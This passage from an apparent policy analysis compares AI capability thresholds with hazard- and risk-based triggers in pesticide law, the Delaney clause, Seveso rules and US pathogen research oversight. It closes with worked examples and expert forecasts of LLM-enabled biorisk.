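| Persists in the environment and builds up in living things, beyond set limits | No | No |

The limits for persistence and bioaccumulation are far more exact than anything in an AI company's framework, and two laboratories can measure the quantities involved and compare results. A substance is "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" if half of it takes more than 60 days to break down in water, or 180 days in soil or sediment, and if its concentration in aquatic organisms reaches more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.

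The cut-off for hormone disruption was much vaguer, because lawmakers adopted it before anyone had agreed how to recognize a hormone disruptor. They gave the European Commission until December 2013 to draft criteria, but the final criteria came only in 2018. In the meantime, officials used a crude proxy, counting any substance they suspected of causing both cancer and reproductive harm as a hormone disruptor.

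### How exposure and need come back in

Both exceptions require officials to consider more than the hazard. The European Union defines negligible exposure as use "in closed systems or in other conditions excluding contact with humans", with residues in food no higher than a default limit. Officials therefore have to judge how farmers will actually use the product. The European Commission's *Technical guidance on the interpretation of points 3.6.3 to 3.6.5* (2015), which was still a draft six years after the regulation, listed measures that reduce exposure for professional users.

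The second exception allows approval for up to five years if nothing else can control a serious danger to plant health. Users must keep exposure to a minimum, and governments must plan how to phase the substance out. The campaign group PAN Europe claims in *Omnibus threatens pesticide rules* that this exception has never been used, because nobody has proved that a substance was essential. But national governments can also grant temporary authorizations in emergencies, and applicants seem to have turned to these because the EU-wide exception is so strict. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June 2026, is meant to clarify the EU-wide exception, partly so that governments depend less on national permits. The European Parliament has postponed its vote on the reform to 2027, according to Boursorama's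 *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

### The Delaney clause

US pesticide law is mainly risk-based. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide if it expects no "unreasonable" harm after weighing the economic and social costs and benefits of using it. A carcinogen that farmers can use with little exposure may therefore be legal in the United States and barred in the EU.

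The best-known exception was the Delaney Clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. It barred any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress added similar clauses for color additives in 1960 and for residues of animal drugs in 1968. The Delaney Clause was a nearly pure hazard trigger, and it made sense when scientists knew of few carcinogens and couldn't say what dose of one was safe.

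Better science made the clause stricter without any change to its wording. Toxicologists tested more chemicals on animals at high doses and found more carcinogens, while chemists learned to detect smaller traces of them in food. If any detectable trace counts, improving the detection limit from one part per million to one part per billion makes the legal limit a thousand times stricter, even with no new evidence about the danger.

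Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks from the Delaney Clause, but the courts stopped them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, after estimating that it would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion users over a lifetime. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause did not allow such exceptions.

For pesticides, the standard depended on whether a residue was in raw or processed food. A residue that was legal on raw tomatoes was also legal in ketchup, unless processing had concentrated it above the raw limit. In that case it counted as an additive, and the Delaney clause's zero-cancer standard applied. The standard for raw food was more lenient because the EPA could also consider the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply", as Mintzer and Osteen explain in *New Uniform Standards for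 Pesticide Residues in Food* (1997). *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the campaign group EWG, estimates that the clause covered perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides, or 1%.

The EPA tried to remove this "Delaney paradox" by disregarding negligible risks, but in 1992 it also lost in court. Congress replaced the clause for pesticide residues in 1996, with no votes against in the House. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* describes the new standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which covers both raw and processed food. The agency has to count exposure from all sources outside work, including drinking water, and consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It has generally accepted an added lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million, so a risk threshold has replaced the hazard trigger.

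In a newspaper column, Meadows (1996) questioned the new policy because of the "huge uncertainties" behind it. She cited a book which concluded that neither the EPA nor the National Academy of Sciences knew how much cancer was caused by pesticides in food. She was right that a risk standard is only as reliable as its data. But the old clause had let regulators weigh risks against benefits for about 99% of food uses, so the new standard tightened the rules for most food while loosening them for a few products.

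The clause still applies to food additives and colors. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency says doesn't occur in humans.

Europe may soon repeat part of this history. The Council's draft would allow officials to lower the residue limits for certain hazardous pesticides in imported food to "technical zero", the smallest amount a laboratory can reliably measure. Several governments preferred the existing risk-based approach, partly because they feared trade disputes. Unlike the Delaney clause, the draft requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment for each substance. But because the limit would depend on what laboratories can measure, it could still fall as their instruments improve.

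### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That autumn the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". Many people thought one of the two agencies had to be wrong.

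The usual explanation is that IARC and EFSA were answering different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer under at least some circumstances, while EFSA advises on whether farmers can use it safely. Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) reported specialists' view that both bodies were probably right in their own contexts. According to GreenFacts, IARC also made clear that a person's cancer risk depends on exposure.

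This explanation is incomplete, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, did the groundwork for EFSA. It found no cancer risk from the intended uses and "in addition" saw no reason to classify glyphosate as a cancer hazard, according to a passage quoted in The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen*. EFSA acknowledged a "strong link" between IARC's criteria and the EU's. EFSA and IARC looked at different evidence, since IARC also considered commercial products that contain glyphosate, and they interpreted the animal studies differently. A Swedish official called IARC's reading of the human evidence "admittedly precautionary but still feasible".

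If EU officials had put glyphosate in category 1B, the cut-off would have applied, and a product that farmers spray on open fields could hardly have qualified for the negligible-exposure exception. Instead, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017 and again in 2023, the second time for ten years. With a hazard trigger, regulators don't have to estimate exposure, but experts can still disagree about the hazard, and then the whole decision depends on which experts the regulator believes.

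### Seveso and the amount on site

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of toxic dioxin. The European directives that followed use a hazard-based trigger that depends on how much of a dangerous substance a site holds. A site that holds at least 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one that holds at least 25 tonnes is in the upper tier. For phosgene, a far more poisonous gas, the limits are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes.

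A site with several toxic substances divides the amount of each by its limit and adds up the results. With 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene, the lower-tier sum is

6 ÷ 10 + 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 1.1

The sum exceeds 1, so the lower-tier duties apply, although neither gas reaches its own limit. The operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce an emergency plan and a safety report that sets out possible accidents and how likely they are. Hazard and quantity determine who must assess the risk, and the assessment then informs the safeguards.

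Operators can avoid these duties by storing less. This is a mild form of manipulation because a smaller stock also reduces the severity of the worst-case accident, although more frequent deliveries can move some of the danger onto the roads.

### The dispute over hazard and risk

In 2011 Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher at King's College London, criticized what he saw as a European drift toward hazard-based regulation. In slides from that year, posted online by the US Department of Agriculture, he described Britain as more risk-based and Denmark and Sweden as more hazard-based. He thought regulators had become more cautious because the public no longer trusted them, and that some languages made it easy to confuse risk with hazard. One of his examples was bisphenol A, which the EU banned from plastic baby bottles in 2011.

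His main objection was that hazard rules can remove useful products that do little harm in practice. *The Risk versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) added that confusing the two terms leads to arbitrary decisions and to rules that differ between countries and agencies.

Ethel Forsberg, a former head of Sweden's chemicals agency, replied in a *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017) that presenting hazard and risk as two separate methods of assessment was confusing. She has a point, because every risk assessment starts by identifying a hazard. The disagreement is about when a regulator knows enough to act without completing the rest of the assessment.

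Supporters of precaution would act early when exposure is hard to predict and mistakes are hard to undo. Both are true of a persistent chemical, which can build up for decades and cannot be recovered once it has spread through rivers and soil. This is a convincing reason for the EU to allow no exceptions for such substances. The argument is weaker for a chemical that breaks down within days and that workers handle only in sealed equipment, because exposure estimates are more reliable and a later ban can still take effect quickly.

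Most of the available figures on outcomes are counts of products rather than illnesses. PAN Europe's *Feedback on Commission's adoption omnibus F&F* reports that 54 active substances have lost approval at renewal since 2011 because of risks to health or the environment. Officials hadn't previously listed 31 of them as "candidates for substitution", a label for substances of particular concern that they want to replace. If the count is right, more than half of the substances that later proved unacceptable lacked this early warning label and were identified through periodic review. The French Sénat's *Omnibus X sécurité alimentaire* cites an industry group's figures showing that the EU approved one new conventional substance in the past six years, while more than 80 left the market.

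Both organizations have a stake in the reform, and neither count measures whether fewer people fell ill or farmers switched to something safer. The industry's figures suggest that the rules have a real drawback, but they don't separate the effect of the hazard cut-offs from that of risk assessments or companies' commercial decisions.

### What carries over to AI

The order of steps in the EU pesticide rules and the Seveso directives suits AI well. A simple hazard check decides which cases need a closer look, and a risk assessment follows where the regulator needs one. Most capability thresholds already work this way, while a capability red line is more like the cut-offs without exceptions.

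The cut-offs also suggest that strict rules make most sense for published model weights. Like a persistent chemical, published weights can't be recalled, and the developer can't predict who will use them. A model that only a few vetted staff can access is more like a chemical in a closed system. An AI rule could include a similar exception for such models, but it would have to define "closed" in advance. The comparison also fails if someone steals the weights, because a developer has to keep out deliberate intruders, while sealed equipment only has to prevent accidents.

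The history of the Delaney clause supports Raman and colleagues' objection to treating every detectable increase in uplift as intolerable. In a trial of how much a model helps novices, 100 times as many participants would shrink the margin of error to about a tenth. Researchers could then detect an improvement as small as one percentage point rather than ten, so a rule against any detectable increase would become stricter even if models stayed the same. A capability threshold should therefore state how much help is too much, as the 1996 law effectively did for pesticide residues.

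The largest difference between chemicals and AI models is that a molecule's hazard is stable. Glyphosate has the same chemical properties as when farmers first sprayed it in the 1970s, and only the evidence about it has changed. A model's abilities can change after release, even if its weights do not, because users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or run several copies together. A capability finding therefore holds only for the model together with the tools and methods the testers used, while a chemical's classification can apply to every batch.

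Capability findings should therefore expire much sooner than pesticide approvals, which at first last up to ten years. The Council wants to extend that to 15. A developer should test again whenever it gives a model substantially better tools, and should treat a negative result as provisional even if the developer itself changes nothing. Chemists also have agreed-upon test guidelines for most of the hazards in the EU's rules, and a customary safety factor of 100. AI testers have no standard factor to account for how much more a determined attacker might get a model to do than a test did.

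Quantity is also harder to regulate for AI than for chemicals. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can double the number of running copies in minutes, much faster than anyone could double a ten-tonne stock of chlorine. A limit on copies could still work inside a company that controls its own computers, for example by requiring closer monitoring when more than a set number of AI agents run at once. It would be of little use for a model whose weights are public, because nobody could count the copies.

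## Pathogen lists, risk groups and definitions of enhanced pathogens

Unlike chemicals, pathogens evolve, and researchers sometimes alter them on purpose. Like AI developers, biosafety regulators must therefore choose safeguards for things whose dangers may be new. US regulators have used pathogen lists, risk groups and definitions of enhanced pathogens as triggers for safeguards.

| Trigger | What someone has to check | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
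|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Whether the agent is on it | A new pathogen that nobody has added yet | A harmless strain of a listed species |
| Risk group | How serious the disease is and whether doctors can treat it | An altered agent that is more dangerous than its natural relative | An altered agent that is much weaker |
| Definition by property | Whether the work is likely to make a pathogen more dangerous | A result that nobody expected | A project that experts wrongly expect to be dangerous |

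### Names, risk groups and containment levels

The US list of select agents names pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. A laboratory must register with the government before holding one, and its staff must pass security checks. An inspector only has to identify the organism, so inspectors will rarely disagree about whether the rule applies.

But a pathogen's name is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A weakened strain may share its name with a deadly one, so regulators have to exempt such strains individually. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) similarly left the milder branch of the mpox virus off its list, unless a sample contained genes that make the other branch more virulent (more able to cause disease). To work properly, the list had to define what it covered partly by the virus's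 properties.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts biological agents into four risk groups. Group 1 agents don't make healthy adults ill. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or fatal disease that may be treatable, and group 4 agents cause serious or fatal disease that usually has no treatment. The groups depend on available treatments as well as the agent's hazard, so a good new drug could justify moving a virus from group 4 to group 3 even though the virus hadn't changed.

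Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, so people easily confuse them with risk groups. A risk group describes the agent, while a biosafety level describes the equipment and working practices that contain it. Staff choose the level by assessing the risk, starting from the agent's risk group and then considering the planned work. HIV is in group 3, for example, but a hospital laboratory can test blood for it at level 2, while a laboratory that grows large amounts of the virus needs level 3. If an agent is too new to have a risk group or a recommended level, under the 2024 policy the institution should assess it from its known properties, its similarity to other agents and the planned experiment.

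Risk groups classify agents mainly as found in nature, so they are less informative for genetically modified agents. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August with a draft biosafety policy, NIH asks whether the groups are still a useful starting point for modified agents, or whether biosafety levels would work better. The draft policy would cover biohazards in general, whereas the current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including a possible exposure. The containment level would then be a trigger for reporting, so assigning a project to level 2 would also reduce what the laboratory has to report.

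### From fifteen agents to a definition

Federal review of risky experiments began with a list of pathogens and toxins. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the US policies to publications about making a highly virulent but poorly transmissible pathogen spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required regular review of federally funded research with "certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins". "Dual use" research has results that people could use for good or harm.

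The 2012 policy required review only if a project involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and also one of seven kinds of experiment, such as those expected to make an agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. This spared most work on the listed agents. However, the policy didn't require review for the same kinds of experiment on unlisted viruses, which included every coronavirus.

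In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework based on a definition rather than a list of named pathogens. A "potential pandemic pathogen" was one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and an "enhanced" one resulted from work that increased either property. Whatever the starting organism, the department had to review a project before funding it if the project could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen.

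The definition still had a gap because it required high virulence. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) point out, Covid has a low fatality rate compared with smallpox or Ebola but caused global devastation because it is so contagious. In 2022, a federal advisory board proposed that pathogens without a high fatality rate should also be able to trigger a review.

A definition by property also requires reviewers to predict results before the work is done. The 2024 policy explains "reasonably anticipated" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers could still interpret "non-trivial" as very different probabilities. Suppose 100 planned projects each have an independent 3% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen. A reviewer who thinks "non-trivial" starts at 10% would clear them all, even though there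 is a 95% chance that at least one will produce such a pathogen. With a 1% threshold, all 100 would go to review, and about 97 of those reviews would turn out to have been unnecessary.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that they had made a chimeric coronavirus, one that combined parts of the original pandemic strain and Omicron. The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. It argued that the hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original strain. Critics replied that it was deadlier to mice than Omicron, the variant then circulating.

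Both comparisons were accurate. The framework covered work that increased a pathogen's virulence, but a hybrid has two parents, and whether its virulence had increased depended on which parent was the baseline. Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline in the same way. Even with the measurements, experts couldn't settle whether the virus was "enhanced". To apply the framework properly, they would also have had to decide what the researchers could reasonably have anticipated before they started.

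Funding was also in dispute. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, university officials said the study fell outside the federal rules because it wasn't federally funded. However, NIH had helped pay for some of the laboratory's tools and wanted to know why it had first learned of the work from the press. If the officials were right, the study needed no federal review, no matter how dangerous the virus was.

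The 2024 policy addressed only part of the baseline problem. It defined an enhanced pathogen by the threat it may pose, "regardless of its progenitor agent", so reviewers could give less weight to the agent it came from. But the work still had to "enhance" something, and the definition didn't specify a baseline for judging enhancement.

### The two categories of 2024

The 2024 policy used all three kinds of trigger and sorted research into two categories. In each, a project had to meet three conditions.

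| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Select agents, all of risk group 4, most of risk group 3, and unclassified human pathogens that need biosafety level 3 or 4 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work is likely to give such potential |
| Expected result | Any of nine, such as resistance to treatment | Any of four, such as greater transmissibility in humans |
| Assessment | Someone could misuse the results to pose a significant threat with little or no modification | The pathogen may significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security |
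| Reviewers | The institution and the funding agency | The same, plus the federal department |

Requiring three conditions reduces false alarms but gives reviewers three chances to miss a dangerous project. If reviewers recognize each condition 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they recognize all three in about 73% (0.9^3) of the projects that meet them.

Researchers could still do work that met the conditions, but they first had to write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) and said it was in many ways clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

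The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Elliott (2025) notes that on 18 June NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review all their projects. They had to apply a definition that several experts had already called vague and too broad.

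The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had specifically excluded its bacterium from the group 3 pathogens listed for Category 1. The broader trigger may have correctly flagged a few of these projects, but the large number of tuberculosis studies suggests that it also produced false alarms that a list would have avoided.

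### From review to prohibition

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after it was due. It applies to any biological agent and names seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts and resistance to treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could have "significant negative societal consequences". If the research merely "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, an independent body must first review it.

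The difference between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" can therefore determine whether a project faces a ban or a review. The policy defines having "the potential" in almost the same words the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Two reviewers could agree that a project has a 15% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether the government may fund it.

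The government calls this a shift from a list-based approach to a "risk-based" one. The new trigger is closer to a capability threshold. It describes a dangerous property and refers to likelihood and consequences in undefined terms, but it isn't a risk threshold in the usual sense because it gives no probability and no measurable severity. One example of a significant consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which could describe a bad flu season or a catastrophe.

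Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of risky research, welcomes the extra review for unclear cases. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argues that no number of lists can cover everything the life sciences will produce. That is a good reason to have a definition as well as a list, but a weaker reason to attach a ban to the definition. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch supports strict controls and had praised the 2024 policy, so his complaint probably doesn't come from opposition to regulation.

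False alarms also matter more now. A researcher whose harmless project meets the definition may lose the funding under the new policy, whereas the 2024 policy added paperwork and a delay. A vague definition seems tolerable as a trigger for review, where experts can sort out the details, but a ban needs a definition that researchers can apply before writing a proposal.

Researchers first judge whether their own work is covered and attest to their judgment in writing. Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project isn't covered. At that maximum rate, a researcher who wrongly clears three projects has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75^3) of having at least one audited. Researchers who fail to recognize and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions. The voluntary frameworks under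 which AI developers judge their own models include no comparable audit.

The policy partly closes the funding gap that the Boston dispute exposed. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must now check all its research against the definitions and report dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others fund. But the prohibition covers only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

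Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review procedures are in place.

Companies that make DNA to order are going through a similar change. From 13 October 2026, the federal screening standard was to require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble something on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported 11 days before the deadline that the promised guidance hadn't appeared. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is much harder than comparing it with a list, which is a routine computer search.

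### What carries over to AI triggers

A list of pathogens resembles a fixed set of AI tests with cut-off scores. Outsiders can easily check whether a pathogen is on the list or a model reaches the cut-offs, and a developer knows in advance what will count. Both also leave out risks that nobody thought of when writing them. A model may help an attacker in a new way without reaching any of the cut-offs, and one that reaches them all may still be of little use to a novice.

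An AI threshold such as "could provide significant uplift" resembles the definition of an enhanced pathogen. It can cover a method of attack that no test anticipated, but people have to decide what counts as "significant" and choose a baseline, as they did in Boston. The 2024 policy's combination seems the best model for AI. A developer could use certain test results as automatic triggers for review and add a broader description to cover dangers the tests miss.

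Property definitions should work better for AI than for pathogens in one respect, because a developer can train a model and test it before release. A biologist who makes an enhanced virus to measure it has already created the hazard, so the decision has to rest on a prediction. Training a model isn't harmless either, as the breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing showed, but the developer can measure the most important abilities while few people have access. Only duties that must begin before or during training have to rest on prediction.

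Laboratories also treat an agent's risk group as only the starting point for choosing the safeguards for a particular job. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but its early policy tied each capability level directly to a set of safeguards. An AI rule could instead use a capability threshold to require an assessment, then set the safeguards according to whether the developer will publish the weights, sell access or use the model internally.

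Pathogens and AI models are less alike in what regulators have to look for. The US government can describe the outcomes it fears in seven lines because a pathogen can become more dangerous in only a few ways, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of abilities. If a developer tested 1,000 of them with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, it would expect ten false alarms even if the model were harmless. Testing fewer abilities would reduce the false alarms but leave more of the model unexamined.

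Pathogens and AI models differ even more in how they can be contained. Select agent rules depend on registering the laboratories that hold physical stocks and controlling transfers between them. A pathogen can multiply, but someone must first obtain or make a sample, which takes skill and equipment. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, so no register could keep track of who holds them.

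A laboratory also tries to keep its pathogen away from everyone outside, but an AI company usually wants millions of people to use its model. Biosafety levels are therefore a useful precedent for guarding weights and containing a model during testing, but they offer little guidance on how to let the public use a model for medicine while preventing its use for weapons.

US agencies can enforce most of these research rules by withdrawing grants. They have much less power over AI companies that pay for training with private money, and a privately funded virus study can escape the federal prohibition for the same reason.

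## Capability thresholds derived from risk thresholds

A developer can use a risk limit to decide where to set its capability threshold, then test its models against the capability threshold alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend this for as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. The risk limit justifies the level of ability chosen as the threshold, and testers can apply that threshold without estimating how many attackers there are.

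### The procedure

Koessler and colleagues list the first three steps below in order. The other three follow from what they write about safeguards, decisions and outdated thresholds.

1. Fix a risk limit.
2. Build a risk model. A complete one is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so the developer can start with a few important scenarios.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit without new safeguards. Useful evidence includes near misses, small-scale harm and trends.
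4. Choose safeguards that would bring the estimate back below the limit.
5. Test each new model, and apply the safeguards if it has the capability.
6. Revise the threshold when the evidence or the world changes.

US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether power plants, including those already running, need a new general requirement.

The procedure may also reduce bias, because staff estimate the risk of a capability that models may not have yet. Koessler and colleagues expect that some pressure to give low estimates will remain, since staff can still see roughly how their estimates will affect later decisions. But that effect is less obvious than when an estimate decides whether a finished model can go on sale.

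They want developers to set the threshold using expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as redundancy, as well as the estimate. A developer might even keep a threshold that looks too high given the estimate, because the capability is very useful or the estimate is doubtful. These can be good reasons, but a company that wants to release a model will find them easily, so it should have to publish them.

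### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and each has a 0.0005 probability of success. The expected number of successes per year is

20 × 0.0005 = 0.01

or one per century on average. The risk limit allows a model to add at most another 0.01. If the model multiplies every group's chance of success by u, it adds

0.01 × (u − 1)

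This reaches the limit when u = 2, so the capability threshold is a doubling of attackers' success.

Testers then find that a new model gives a fivefold uplift. Without safeguards, it would add 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 successes per year, four times the limit. If safeguards stop a share s of the attackers from using the model, the added risk is 0.04 × (1 − s), so s must be at least 75% to meet the limit.

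The table shows what happens if the number of attempts is different and everything else stays the same.

| Attempts per year | Expected successes without the model | Uplift at which the limit is reached | Attackers that safeguards must stop if uplift is fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 11-fold | None |
| 20 | 0.01 | 2-fold | 75% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.1-fold (a 10% increase) | 97.5% |

Nobody can directly observe the number of attempts in the first column, because groups that fail or give up rarely announce it. Yet varying that number moves the capability threshold from an elevenfold uplift to a 10% one. An analyst who assumes 20 attempts has therefore largely set the threshold before any testing.

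The strictest threshold, a 10% improvement, is too small for testers to apply. In the laboratory trial described earlier, 6.6% of novices without AI models completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative improvement on that rate, and the real one had 153 people in total. A developer that assumes 200 attempts per year would in practice have to treat almost any model that might help as above the threshold.

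The 75% figure also assumes that all attackers are equally likely to succeed. Suppose five skilled groups each have a 0.0014 chance of success and the other 15 each have a 0.0002 chance. The average is still 0.0005. If the safeguards stop only the 15 weaker groups, they have stopped 75% of attackers, but the model still adds 5 × 0.0014 × 4 = 0.028 successes per year, almost three times the limit. Skilled attackers are probably also better at getting past safeguards, so a derivation should account for which attackers the safeguards stop as well as how many.

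### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to connect capabilities to risk by asking people. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and with various safeguards in place. These are some of the median answers from the experts:

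| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

These answers are enough for a rough derivation. The invented limit used earlier allows 0.5 percentage points of added risk per year. Matching the virologists would add 1.2 points, well above that limit. Enabling half of non-experts would add 0.95 points, which the two safeguards would reduce to 0.1.

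The written test raised the estimate more than the laboratory ability did, which is odd because making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about one. The difference could be due to chance, since the sample was small. Experts may also have thought that an AI system this good at virology would help both trained biologists and novices.

The estimates also don't isolate the effect of one model. Participants assumed that AI in general had the ability by early 2026, in which case AI would probably be much better by 2028. Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect this expected progress. In that case, a developer that used the whole increase as the marginal risk of its own release would set its capability threshold too low.

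The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached the test threshold by April 2025, matching the top virologists. Most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. If the conditional estimates were right, the baseline should then have risen to about 1.5%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people almost the same question after August 2025, and the median answer was again 0.3%. This was a different group, and some may have taken into account the safeguards that companies had added by then. Even so, forecasters had earlier associated a model passing the written test with a fivefold risk, and they seem to have been much less worried once a model had passed it.

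The amount of disagreement among experts in the first survey is harder to determine. The Forecasting Research Institute published a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the median, but these show how precisely the survey estimated the median, not how far apart individual answers were. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If everyone thought a capability made the risk five times as high, a forecaster at the bottom of that range would expect it to add 0.02 percentage points, far below the 0.5-point limit, while one at the top would expect it to add 4 points.

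### A threshold in terms of a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if someone repeated the laboratory trial in 2026 and got different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A limit of 0.5 added percentage points allows a total risk of up to 0.8%. Linear interpolation between these estimates puts the corresponding capability threshold at about 29% of novices completing the core tasks. A limit of 0.1 points would put it at 10%.

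This is a better threshold than a test score because it describes something close to the dangerous task, and a trial can measure it. In the 2025 trial, 5.2% of novices with models succeeded. Forecasters who knew this result expected 7% to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. They therefore expected models to pass the stricter threshold by about the end of the decade but remain far from the looser one. But their record on dates is poor, as o3's virology result showed.

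### Righetti's model of lone attackers

When survey respondents give only a final probability, readers can't see which assumption produced it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built an explicit risk model for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He had worked on the survey, so the model and the survey aren't fully independent. The model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would evade the police and other defenses, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

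Righetti examined an AI system that lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack to a standard that expert judges find satisfactory. He estimates that, without safeguards, such a system would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped would grow elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk would grow only sevenfold because most of the additional people would be less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

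His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the capability and 0.15% to 13% with it. He attributes much of the uncertainty to the unknown rate at which trained biologists become radicalized. This rate corresponds to the number of attempts, which changed the threshold in the worked example.

AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that the prospect of success would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try. Multiplying out his central values without this assumption gives a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1%, and the added risk falls from about 0.9 percentage points to a little over 0.5. A laboratory trial of novices can't show which figure is right, because it measures how well participants do, not how many people would want to carry out an attack.

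Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five of the generalist forecasters) made their own estimates with the model. Their medians were 0.1% without the capability and 0.6% with it. Under a 0.5-point limit, that increase would put the capability exactly at the threshold, while Righetti's estimate would put it well above. The reviewers' broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read a draft of his reasoning first. For some inputs, individual reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

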